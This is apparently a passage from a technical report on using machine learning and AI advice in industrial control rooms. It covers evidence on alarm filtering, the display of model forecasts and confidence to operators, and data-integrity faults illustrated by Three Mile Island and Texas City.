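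Finding the first cause is harder than finding the first alarm. Manca and Fay point out that limits can be set so that a critical alarm isn't the first to sound. Li and colleagues estimate how much information flows from each alarm variable to the others and draw a graph of likely causes. They report that identifying the source of a fault takes 20 to 30 minutes from when it spreads. Their method is useful for redesigning an alarm system but too slow for the reactor in the example. The graph also depends on the settings. Lengthening the data window from 10 samples to 15 reduced the number of causal links from 43 to 17.

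Large language models may be better at diagnosis than fixed rules. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave a general-purpose model the information an operator would have about the Tennessee Eastman plant. The model diagnosed the fault and chose from a limited set of actions, and a separate program checked its choice. In 15 runs where the basic controls would have let the plant trip, the model identified the cause every time, while a table of fixed rules identified it twice.

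However, the score of 15 out of 15 came from an easier test than a filter would face. The model chose from a list of 12 diagnoses and usually had several tries in a run. A run counted as a success if any of them was right, whereas an operator would act on the first. In one run with less reasoning effort, the model misdiagnosed a feed composition problem as a sticking valve, and the plant tripped. More surprisingly, the rule table kept the plant within its limits in all 15 runs, although its diagnosis was nearly always wrong or missing.

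Tamascelli and colleagues took 26,473 alarm records from the ammonia plant, most of them from a month in which a power failure forced a shutdown, and trained a model to predict which alarms would return within 30 minutes of an operator acknowledging them. The model was 99.5% accurate on 8,824 test records, but it caught only two of the 41 recurrences. It also gave two false warnings, so it made 41 errors in total, the same number as a program that always answered "no" would have made.

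Tamascelli and colleagues then lowered the model's threshold from 50% to 1.2%. At this setting, the model flagged 110 records and caught about 37 of the 41 recurrences, with 73 false warnings. They chose the threshold using the test records, so the model would probably do worse on new ones. Still, a list of 110 records, about a third of them real recurrences, would be a good way to direct an operator's attention. Using the model for suppression would be riskier, because the 8,714 records it didn't flag included four real recurrences.

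Three of these four studies used the same simulated plant, so they are less independent than they look. Public alarm data are scarce, so Manca released another set in *Nuclear Power Plant Alarm Dataset* in 2024. None of the four studies measured whether operators did better with the filter.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, did measure this. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, to run a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each of four groups had 23 people and a different level of support:

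- Group 1 had the full set of alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had paper procedures and a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, which the researchers call alarm prioritisation.
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures.
- Group 4 also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained the possible consequences and listed the steps to take.

Each participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant also had to regulate a pump to maintain the pressure. In the third, an alarm flood, cooling failed in the heat-recovery section, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field worker was assumed to have fixed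 the problem.

Prioritisation made little difference in the two simpler scenarios. In the flood, Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034), with an error defined as the reactor reaching its very-high temperature alarm. The consequences also seemed less severe, but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

The effects of the AI advice followed the opposite pattern. In both simpler scenarios, Group 4 reacted faster than Group 3 and restored the pressure sooner, with p-values that round to zero. In the second scenario, Group 4 also set the pump more accurately and had less severe consequences. In the flood, the only significant difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms, which isn't obviously good or bad. With 21 people in each of these groups after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The AI system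 also combined early detection with advice, so the better results in the simpler scenarios may come mainly from the early detection.

Two of the flood results are probably less unfavourable to prioritisation than they look. Group 2 had a longer "response time", which was better in this scenario because the term meant how long the participant kept the temperature from spiking. Group 2 also set the cooling less accurately than Group 1, but accuracy was measured as the squared distance from the middle of the recommended range, and a participant can be some way from the middle and still prevent overheating. The researchers also replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score on that scale.

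The number of statistical tests is a more serious problem. Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests on the 87 participants they analysed and mention no correction for multiple testing. At the usual 5% level, about five tests would be significant by chance. About 25 were, so the support clearly had some effects. But a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0005. The faster recovery with AI advice would meet that threshold, but the lower error rate with prioritisation would miss it by a wide margin.

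The researchers also built two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the flood, the two models give different results for which group did best.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues favour the first row and conclude that prioritised alarms with paper procedures worked best in the hardest scenario. Their reading of the data seems right, because the logistic regression treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4. This pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall and makes a peak at Group 2 hard to detect. In both models, however, even the best group failed about half the time.

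The number of alarms was the best single predictor of error in the Bayesian analysis. This does not prove that fewer alarms prevent errors, because a participant who loses control of the reactor will set off more alarms. The experiment gives moderate support for filtering out non-critical alarms during an alarm flood and good evidence that AI advice helps with simple faults. It is worth repeating with working operators, who know their plant and have dealt with such floods before.

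### True warnings that nobody sees

In the simulator, the researchers knew which alarms mattered, but the people who run the filter in a plant usually don't. When the filter shows a false warning, the operator complains and an engineer adjusts a setting, but nobody complains about a true warning that the filter hides. In the cooling-pump upset, for example, the operator saves the reactor and considers the filter a success while the seal on the feed pump keeps leaking.

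Almost all the feedback therefore pushes the settings towards hiding more. Retraining makes this worse if the model learns from operators' responses. Operators can't respond to a type of warning that the filter always hides, and the lack of responses will look like evidence that those warnings were unimportant.

A filter can hide true warnings, but operators also miss them without one. In a flood of alarms like the one at Milford Haven, operators will miss most of them, and a filter that hid only one real warning in fifty would be a great improvement. This is a good reason to have a filter, but whether a particular filter is good enough depends on how many true warnings it hides, which most plants have no way of counting.

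Success is usually measured by the percentage reduction in alarms, which doesn't show whether operators lost any warnings they needed. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) gives the vendor's figure for the Petromidia refinery. Emerson's software helped engineers there find the alarms that sounded most often and check proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression. Some alarms had been permanently active in normal running, so much of the reduction was probably harmless. But even if one of the removed alarms had been the only warning of a fire, the reported reduction would still be over 95%.

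British water companies may eventually provide better evidence. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reports that a project to sort control-room alarms with machine learning had completed its designs by November 2026 but had not yet developed the tool. The developers could design the tool to count the true warnings it hides from the start.

### Safeguards and what they cost

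The simplest safeguard is a list of items that the filter may never suppress, merge or delay. It might include gas detection, a fault in the safety instrumented system, and any alarm for which the operator's response is the last protection before serious harm. Such lists grow because somebody will want to add an item after every incident, and nobody will want to be responsible for removing one. The plant can test the list by replaying past upsets. If the protected items alone produce more than ten notifications in ten minutes, the list is too long to work as a safeguard.

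The filter should also log everything it hides, with the time, the rule or model version responsible, and whether the operator saw the item later. Storage is cheap, but reading the log takes an engineer's time. The log could also embarrass the company after an accident by showing that the filter hid a warning. Some managers may prefer not to keep a log for that reason, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

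Someone then has to check a sample of the hidden items, and the sample must be large to show that very few are true warnings. If an engineer checks 300 random items and finds no true warnings, the real share could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). If the filter hides 1,000 items a day, that could mean up to about ten true warnings a day. To show that the share is below one in 10,000, the engineer would have to check 30,000 items without finding a true warning, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per item.

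Choosing the sample deliberately is far more efficient. The engineer can check every hidden item with a severe possible consequence and a smaller random sample of the others. They can also work backwards from real events. When a technician finds the leaking seal, the engineer searches the log for that pump and finds the score that the filter merged with the reactor's at 10:04. This takes minutes and leads directly to a better merging rule. Working backwards misses warnings of events that never fully developed, so the random sample is still necessary.

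The last safeguard is a path to the operator that doesn't pass through any model. In the cooling-pump upset, the fixed-limit alarms take this path, so they still sound if the filter fails or gets the situation wrong. The operator should also get a separate notification if the filter stops working. Alhazmi's rule table suggests that such a path can be valuable even if it is poor at diagnosis, since the plant stayed within its limits in every dangerous run.

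The drawback is that the operator has more to read. The three filtered outputs would appear beside perhaps a dozen ordinary alarms about the same pump trip, and in a severe upset the ordinary alarms alone can amount to a flood. Engineers can reduce them with reviewed and tested deadbands and state-based rules. If a model could suppress them too, a single error in the model could remove both the forecast and the alarm meant to back it up. A reasonable compromise is to let models group outputs and move them up the list, but let only fixed rules hide them. The operator would see somewhat more than necessary, but an engineer could look up why anything was hidden.

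## How the screen should present what a model says

In the cooling-pump upset, three forecasts pass the filter while every temperature on the screen may still look normal. The operator has to see within seconds that these are forecasts, how soon each one needs a response and how far to trust it. Standards for control-room screens specify how to show some of this, and experiments provide partial guidance on the rest.

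### Display standards and the four levels

The international standard for these screens is IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), which IEC derived from ISA-101 (2015). A plant that follows it writes a display philosophy of general principles and a style guide that turns them into exact rules, such as the colour of a stopped pump. Engineers then build a toolkit of reusable symbols, so that a valve looks the same on every screen. They test the displays, train operators to use them and formally review later changes. Fermilab's *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* is an example of such a style guide. Its developers plan to revise it at least once a year, and they mark in grey the areas that still lack detailed rules.

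Retraining a model can change what a display means even if its design stays the same. Suppose the screen marks every forecast above 80% as "likely", and a new version of the model gives 85% to events that the old version put at 70%. The word will now appear more often. The formal review should therefore cover retraining too.

Vendors' products may also come with their own screens. IEC accepts that a plant can't always make these uniform, and advises the owner to assess formally how each one departs from the plant's philosophy and whether the difference needs correcting. An assistant that opens a chat window in the vendor's house colours is a good candidate for this assessment.

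Öberg (2026) explains in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, that designers commonly draw the plant in shades of grey and keep strong colour for abnormal conditions. A red mark is much harder to spot on a screen where running pumps are green and water pipes are blue. One display designer told Öberg that people often misunderstand this use of colour.

ISA-101 also arranges displays in four levels of detail, which are unrelated to the Purdue model's levels of computing. Level 1 is an overview, Level 2 covers one process unit, Level 3 gives the detail needed for a task, and Level 4 holds diagnostics for troubleshooting. Machine learning does not appear in any of IEC 63303's clause headings, so the placement of model outputs below is a suggestion based on what the operator does with each one.

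| Output | Where the operator first sees it | Where the detail goes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that counts as an alarm | Level 1 and the alarm list | Level 2: trend and deadline; Level 3: response |
| Anomaly score | Level 2, as a mark on the unit | Level 4: the instruments that contributed most |
| Estimate of an unmeasured quantity | Level 2 or 3, where a reading would be | Level 4: inputs and recent errors |
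| Fault diagnosis | Level 3, beside the suspected equipment | Level 4: evidence and other possible causes |
| Recommendation | Level 3, beside the documented response | Level 4: assumptions |
| Control action | Level 2, as a "model in control" mark | Level 3: limits and the off switch |
| Generated summary | A log or handover screen, away from live values | The original log entries |
| State of the model itself | Level 1, as one small indicator | Level 4: version and past accuracy |

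The Fermilab guide's developers design for operators first and serve engineers through separate tools or optional layers. A data scientist may want a chart of the model's most influential inputs on the main screen, but under this approach it would go in one of those tools or layers.

### Evidence from an ethylene plant

The best-known test of these ideas took place in 2004, when 21 professional operators at a North American ethylene plant volunteered to deal with test incidents. According to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), ten used a traditional single-window display and eleven used a multi-window design based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, gives these results:

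| Measure | Traditional display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the problem before an alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Handled the problem successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Time to complete the task | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

These differences are large, but the two groups came from different units and each used the display it already knew. Some of the gap may come from the units, the training or the people. The designs also differed in more than one way, so the study can't separate the effect of colour from that of having several windows.

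EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) compared traditional and "high-performance" graphics on a simulator of a coal-fired power station. The comparison would be more convincing if each operator had tried both designs and the investigators had no stake in the result. One investigator, Hollifield, had already co-written a guide to the high-performance style.

Despite these doubts, the first row of the table is relevant to anyone considering buying a predictive model. Operators with the new display noticed nearly half of the problems on the screen before an alarm went off. A plant with cluttered displays might therefore get some of its early warning more cheaply by redrawing them than by buying a model.

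### Telling a forecast from a measurement

Colour already marks abnormal conditions, so the screen has to distinguish forecasts from measurements by shape, line style, position and wording. A trend can show measured values as a solid line and predicted values as a dashed line, with a vertical line marking the present. An estimated tank level can appear in an outlined box with the letters "EST". Using the same conventions on every screen, including the vendor's, matters more than which conventions are chosen.

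Whether a forecast should have colour at all is a difficult question. The IEC defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance during which the control system can't keep the process within normal operating parameters. A reactor at 152°C isn't in one yet, even if a model predicts it will reach 180°C. But if the plant has classified the forecast as an alarm, the operator needs to see its priority. A reasonable solution is to show the forecast as a hollow symbol in the priority colour and keep the reactor and its current temperature grey. A forecast that is only an alert gets the hollow symbol without the alarm colour.

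A predicted line also depends on what the operator does next. In Öberg's mock-up of an oil-separation display, an AI-generated trend line shows how much sediment and water is expected to remain in the oil if the operator follows the recommended action. An operator who glances at it may conclude that the problem will go away on its own. The main line should assume that nobody intervenes. The line for the recommended action can appear when the operator opens the recommendation, with a label such as "if you cut the feed now".

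Every forecast needs three clock times on the screen: the time it was made, the predicted time of the event, and the latest time at which a response would still help. The first is easy to leave out, but without it a frozen forecast looks the same as a steady one. A pulp-mill operator told Öberg that an AI monitoring system was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged a lot, which is when operators are likely to be relying on it. If a model normally updates every minute, the dashed forecast line could fade after three missed updates, with the words "No update since 14:04" beside it.

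The software should also remove forecasts from the screen once their time has passed. If the model predicted overheating by 14:30 and the temperature is still normal at 14:31, the software should remove the forecast and log that the event did not happen. If it removes a forecast before then, the screen should show the reason.

### Confidence as a number, a band or a word

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps to show how confident a system is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 undergraduates each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. A decision aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant it was 90% or 60% likely to be right. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy,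 speed or workload, but the students did use them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both good and bad, and took longer to decide.

McGuirl and Sarter got a better result in 2006 with pilots using an aid for in-flight icing. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. The likely reason, according to the 2024 paper, is that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low.

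The following figures assume that half of the advice comes with each label, that there are two options, and that the person has nothing else to go on. A pilot who always follows the icing aid is right 57% of the time, the average of 89% and 25%. Rejecting the low-confidence advice raises this to 82%, the average of 89% and 75%. In the vehicle experiment, rejecting low-confidence advice would lower the score from 75% to 65%, because advice with a 60% chance of being right is still better than its opposite. The label could only help those students as a cue to check more carefully.

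A confidence display is therefore most useful when its grades lead to different actions. If the operator should cut the feed whenever overheating is more than 50% likely, the difference between 70% and 90% takes time to read but doesn't change what the operator should do. A plant could use three grades: below 10% the software only logs the forecast, from 10% to 50% a field worker checks the equipment, and above 50% the operator prepares to act. The thresholds would differ by hazard. The screen would show the word for the grade, and the operator could see the exact probability with one click.

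Graded warnings have some experimental support. In *Fault diagnosis with multi-state alarms in a nuclear power control simulator*, participants performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted them more. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, also cite research in which three-stage alarms reduced the performance problems of yes-or-no alarms. But when Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid's certainty as a number, a percentage or a ratio such as 39:1, none of these formats improved how people used the aid.

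*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests why the findings differ. The studies that found a benefit gave people a second task, so they had less time to check and probably relied more on the grade. Operators usually have other work too, which is a moderately good reason to expect grades to help them.

A shaded band around a predicted line works better for a temperature or a level than a single percentage, because it shows how the uncertainty grows over time. The style guide has to define what the band means, for example that 80% of past outcomes fell inside it. Otherwise some operators will mistake its edge for the worst case.

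All of these displays assume a calibrated probability. Without one, the screen should show none.

### How much to explain, and when

Human-factors researchers call automation transparent when the operator can see directly what it is responsible for, what it is doing and what effects it has. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most relevant test for a control room. Licensed crews took part in three studies on full-scope simulators, which reproduce an entire nuclear plant. In two studies, the screens showed more about the automation of single components, such as interlocks and controllers, and the crews appeared to perform better. In the third, software took over the steps of operating procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not recur.

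The learned controller at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves, is fairly close to the component-level automation in these studies. Software agents that make decisions across a whole unit are closer to the procedure automation. Vendors can't assume that adding a running commentary on an agent's activities will help.

More explanation can also do harm. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 simulator experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The paper also reviews tests of the leading framework, which adds information in steps, first the system's goals, then its reasoning, then the outcome it expects. Performance and trust sometimes improved from step to step, but the results for workload were mostly weak or insignificant, and the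 paper judges it premature to call the framework validated.

Transparency worked better for the students with the vehicle aid. In half of their missions, a detailed display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. With this display, they decided faster, reported less workload and accepted more of the correct advice. But they had only become more willing to agree with the aid, and were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the errors were visible on the screen as a missing symbol or a wrong figure.

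That result is a reason to be wary of relying on explanations as a safeguard. In a plant where the model is usually right, an explanation that encourages operators to agree with it will seem to work well until the model is wrong. Gegoff and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Transparency helped people reject bad advice from an unreliable aid, but they still accepted too much bad advice from a reliable one, perhaps because they no longer read the details closely.

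Extra information may not help much by itself. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people scrutinised additional information more when they had no recommendation, but it improved their performance only when they had one. A chart of contributing instruments next to an unexplained anomaly score therefore looks unpromising, because the operator might study it for minutes without understanding the situation any better.

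Plants can explain some of how a model works to operators before their shift. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that participants in a simulated ship-navigation task followed an aid's advice more and avoided collisions better when told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Teaching operators in training that the reactor model relies heavily on coolant flow would save space on the screen.

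There is less evidence on newer assistants. *AutoGraph* (2025) describes software that automates procedures in digital nuclear control rooms. Six graduate students tried it on a simulator, with a reward for whoever finished fastest, and none of them left out a step. However, they also used a verification card that nuclear plants already have for preventing omissions, so the result can't be attributed to the software. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, which had far more participants, AI advice helped with simple faults but brought no clear benefit in the alarm flood.

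A forecast on the main display probably needs only one line of explanation, which should point to evidence the operator can check. "Main evidence: low coolant flow" is better than a paragraph about heat balances because someone can read the gauge. The rest of the explanation belongs at Level 4, for use when there is time.

### What an empty panel means

A panel with no warning can mean that the model predicts no trouble, or that the model has stopped working. The operator should watch the plant differently in each case, so the screen should show a different message for each.

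| State of the model | Example message | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Running, no event forecast | No overheating forecast before 14:30. Updated 14:00 | Monitors as usual |
| Outside tested conditions | No forecast: feed at 118%, tested to 100% | Watches the temperature directly |
| No usable data | No forecast since 13:52: coolant data missing | Watches directly and reports the fault |
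| Switched off | Off since 09:10 for maintenance | Watches directly until it is back |
| Failed | Model fault at 13:40. Engineer notified | Watches directly; takes over any control action |

The screen shows "no overheating forecast" because the model misses some events. A green light or the word "safe" would imply that overheating had been ruled out.

Operators most want help in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to show forecasts even outside the tested range. But nobody knows how often the model's 80% forecasts would come true there. Removing the probability from the main display but keeping the raw forecast at Level 4 seems a fair compromise. The software will miss some unfamiliar conditions, so the absence of an out-of-range message is only weak evidence that conditions are within the tested range.

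Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong when automation is hidden. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong and the pilots fought a system that their manual did not mention. Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for a larger system. A plant would make a similar mistake if it used a general "control system fault" lamp to signal that a model had failed.

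Operators need to know whether a model is running if they rely on its forecasts or might have to take over valves from it. Hidden automation isn't always dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, but drivers don't have to plan around it.

### A predicted overheating, drawn badly and well

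In the R-201 example, the reactor is at 152°C at 14:00, and the model gives an 80% probability that it will reach 180°C between 14:20 and 14:30. The operator would have to cut the feed by 14:14, but the coolant flow meter reports an internal fault.

In the bad version, a red box headed "AI ALERT" appears in the middle of the display and covers the reactor's temperature trend. The box contains the message "R-201 overheating: 97%", four sentences of generated text and a large "Accept" button. Behind it, the trend continues as a solid red line to 180°C. At 14:05 the model stops updating and the box closes.

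Almost everything in this box misleads the operator. The red and the wording make the reactor seem too hot already. The 97% is an anomaly score, but the operator will take it for a probability. The box gives no deadline and doesn't mention the faulty meter, and its button encourages the operator to act before checking anything. When the box closes, the operator will probably think the danger has passed.

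The good version is a panel with a permanent place beside the reactor on the Level 2 display. When there is nothing to report, it carries one of the messages in the table above. At 14:00 it changes to this:

| Part of the panel | Content |
|---|---|
| Heading | PREDICTED: R-201 reaches 180°C between 14:20 and 14:30 |
| Likelihood | Likely (about 8 in 10) |
| Respond by | 14:14, by cutting the feed |
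| Main evidence | Low coolant flow |
| Check first | Coolant flow meter reports a fault; read the local gauge |
| Updated | 14:00, next update 14:01 |

Below the text, a solid grey line shows the measured temperature up to the present. From there, a dashed line inside a shaded band shows the predicted temperature if nobody intervenes, and a small tick marks 14:14. A hollow symbol in the medium-priority colour appears next to the reactor on the Level 1 overview. One button opens the documented response at Level 3, where the feed control is.

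The operator can now see that the main evidence comes from the faulty instrument, and sends a field worker to the gauge. If the model stops updating at 14:05, the panel stays where it is. The dashed line fades and the last line of text changes to "No update since 14:04", but the deadline remains because nobody has ruled out the overheating.

Six lines are still a lot to read during a plant upset. If several forecasts are active, the panel could show only the heading, deadline and check for each. The plant should also test the design on a simulator before using it, and the test must include some wrong forecasts. Otherwise, a panel that only makes operators agree with forecasts faster would score well.

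### Screens that rearrange themselves

Software that identifies which unit is in trouble could rearrange the whole display around the problem, and generative AI could compose a new screen for each situation. The attraction is that operators would spend less time searching. Öberg's interviewees described displays that had grown crowded because engineers add to them and rarely remove anything. One wanted the screen to play down stable signals and emphasise fast-changing ones. An operator leader hoped that AI would highlight things people stop noticing after looking at the same screen for too long.

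Yet both interviewees who worked in operations were wary of a changing layout. The operator had learned where everything was and expected changes to slow the search for a fault. The operator leader compared it to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. An AI specialist warned of a "danger zone" when reaction times are short, because the operator has to track the screen's behaviour as well as the plant's.

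The interviews are a limited basis for design. Öberg's abstract refers to eight operators, but the list of participants includes only one operator and one operator leader, both from pulp and paper. The others were designers, managers and specialists. The thesis is about oil and gas, but none of the interviewees from that industry was an operator.

The need for testing is a stronger argument for a fixed layout. Under the IEC life cycle, engineers test each display and train people on it before it goes into service. If software can put any of four items in each of ten regions, there are 4^10 possible screens, or just over a million. Engineers can't test them all, and an operator may see one for the first time during an emergency. A changing layout also makes it harder for two people to discuss what they see, particularly over the radio or at a shift change.

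Öberg proposes limiting the adaptation. The most important of the thesis's six principles is that content may change only within fixed regions of the screen. Alarm lists stay where they are, colour keeps its usual meaning, and the operator can always override or ignore the adaptive features. This approach is sensible, and the panel for R-201 follows it.

Öberg would also reduce adaptation as time pressure rises, to spare operators the extra monitoring. This principle is harder to accept. If help disappears from the screen when an upset begins, the display changes when that is most disruptive, and the timing depends on software detecting the upset. It would be safer to keep the panel short all the time, so that it looks the same in an emergency. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes varying the amount of explanation according to a model of the person's trust and workload. This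 raises a similar problem, because a wrong estimate could remove a reason that the operator needed.

Öberg also tested three of the principles by giving six designers ten minutes to read them and sketch a display. All six found the principles clear, but no two sketches were alike, even among the four designers who chose the principle about alarm handling. Öberg sees this as useful flexibility. In a control room, though, each plant would still have to write the details into its style guide, or vendors following the same principles would produce screens that don't match. The thesis contains static mock-ups and no working prototype, so it can't show whether limited adaptation improves an operator's performance. Herdt and colleagues tested a working system that changed how alarms looked according to the operator's gaze, and found that students liked it but controlled their tank no better.

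A model can save the operator some searching without rearranging the screen. When reactor R-201 has a problem, a button in a fixed place could offer the reactor's cooling display, which engineers drew and tested in advance. The operator decides whether to open it, and the overview stays visible on another screen. Letting a model generate its own charts is much easier to justify when an engineer is investigating yesterday's shutdown, because a confusing layout then wastes only a few minutes and nobody has to act on it urgently.

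## Whether the data on the screen can be trusted

A well-designed panel shows wrong values as clearly as right ones. In the R-201 example, the operator avoided ruining a healthy batch because of a note that the coolant flow meter was faulty. Many data faults come without such a note, and a model can turn a faulty reading into a forecast that looks nothing like the original error.

Data integrity is the property that what the screen shows is a complete, timely, unaltered and traceable account of what the instruments measured or the software computed. SCSC uses the word more narrowly. Among the 24 properties in its guidance, integrity means only that data are correct, true and unaltered. Six properties matter most in a control room:

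| Part | What it requires | How reactor R-201 could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value is close enough to the real quantity for its use | The thermometer reads 4°C low |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | Ten minutes of coolant readings are absent |
| Timeliness | The value is as recent as its use requires | The temperature on the screen is from 13:50 |
| Consistency | All values follow the same units and conventions | One pressure is absolute and another is relative to the atmosphere |
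| Traceability | Someone can follow the value back to its source | Nobody knows which thermometer supplied the 152°C |
| Protection from alteration | Nobody changes the value without authority and a record | A technician enters a test value and forgets to remove it |

SCSC defines accuracy as having enough detail for the intended use, and fidelity as how well data match the real world. The table combines the two. Whether data have lost a property also depends on what they are used for. A level reading that is a minute old is fine for a reservoir but may be too old for a reactor.

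Data integrity overlaps with model accuracy, but a plant can have one without the other. If a model forecasts overheating that never happens and the screen shows that forecast correctly, the model is wrong but the data are sound. If the latest forecast is right but the screen still shows yesterday's, the model is right but the data on the screen are out of date. Integrity also overlaps with cybersecurity, since an attacker may alter readings. But most of the faults in the table can occur without an attacker, and cybersecurity also includes keeping data secret, among other things.

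### Three Mile Island and Texas City

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve on the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. An indicator light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

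The light worked as designed, and nobody had tampered with it, but it showed the command sent to the valve and was mistaken for a measurement of the valve's position. A model would have made the same mistake if engineers had labelled the signal "relief valve position" in its training data. Command and position nearly always agree, so the training data would have contained almost no examples of the two differing. Given a falling pressure and a "closed" valve, the model would probably have indicated a leak elsewhere.

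A temperature sensor in the pipe downstream was an independent check, because escaping steam heats the pipe. It read high, but a small leak had kept the pipe warm for months, so the operators were used to high readings. A model trained on data from those months would also have classified them as normal.

At BP's Texas City refinery, the misleading value was a real measurement. On March 23, 2005, operators were starting up a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separates light and heavy hydrocarbons. The tower overfilled, and liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The levels below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

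| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The level transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It weighed a body that hung in the liquid and seemed lighter as the liquid rose around it. Once the liquid covered the body, the reading could go no higher. Heating then made the liquid less dense, so it supported the body less and the reading fell.

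Investigators found the transmitter working but calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. The hot liquid in the tower was about 0.55 times as dense as water. When submerged in liquid of that density, a transmitter of this kind reads 78% of its range, which is what the screen showed. Its calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and technicians said they had no access to the sheet.

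A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The outflow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, although the outflow valve was shut.

Even so, the flow readings were enough to expose the error. At 10:10 a.m. the tower was receiving 20,000 barrels a day, and no heavy product really left until 12:59 p.m., 169 minutes later. If the feed was steady and the false outflow had been real, the tower would still have gained about 1,870 barrels:

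(20,000 − 4,100) × 169 / 1,440 ≈ 1,870

A falling level was inconsistent with that figure. The startup procedure did not include a step for operators to calculate the figure, and the screen that showed the outflow did not show the feed.

An anomaly detector would have had 18 startups from the previous five years to learn from. The level had also gone beyond the transmitter's range in 14 of them, and the refinery had treated none of the 18 as abnormal. On the day of the explosion the liquid heated up by 73°F an hour, above the permitted 50°F, but most of the recorded startups had exceeded 100°F an hour. The detector could easily have given a low anomaly score to a tower that was about to overflow. A model trained to estimate the level would have learned to reproduce the transmitter's error, because its training labels would have come from the transmitter. An engineer's material-balance rule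 would have caught the problem, but a learned version might have treated the mismatch between flows and level as normal because it was common in earlier startups.

The maintenance records were unreliable too. They included closed work orders for the failed alarm, though workers told CSB that nobody had completed the repairs. One of the orders showed no labour or materials. A model that used those records would have counted the alarm as repaired.

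### From the thermometer to the screen

The table shows how the temperature of reactor R-201 passes from the sensor through the forecasting model to the operator. It also includes the model's other inputs. The examples are illustrative.

| Where | Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Frozen reading | The value stays at 152.0°C while the reactor warms | Flag a signal that lacks its usual small variations |
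| Transmitter | Changed scaling | A new transmitter covers 0–250°C but the control system assumes 0–200°C, so 152°C appears as 122°C | Heat the sensor to a known temperature and read the screen |
| Network | Stale value | The link fails at 13:50 and the last value stays on the screen | Compare the time of measurement with the present |
| Network | Clock error | The model's clock is five minutes fast, so the deadline appears as 14:19 instead of 14:14 | Compare every clock with a common source |
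| Historian | Silently filled gap | Software repeats 152°C for ten minutes while the reactor reaches 167°C | Count the real readings and mark the filled ones |
| Model input | Wrong unit | The model expects absolute pressure but gets pressure relative to the atmosphere, about 1 bar lower | Store the unit with the value and compare a second instrument |
| Model | Input outside the training range | Feed is high while coolant flow is low | Measure how far the whole set of inputs is from the training data |
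| Model | Drift | Deposits slow the cooling, so forecasts come out too low | Compare forecasts with later temperatures |
| Model | Wrong version | A restart loads version 3.1 instead of 3.2 | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the approved one |
| Anywhere | Deliberate falsification | Someone replays an hour of normal readings | Number and sign each message, and compare an instrument on a separate path |

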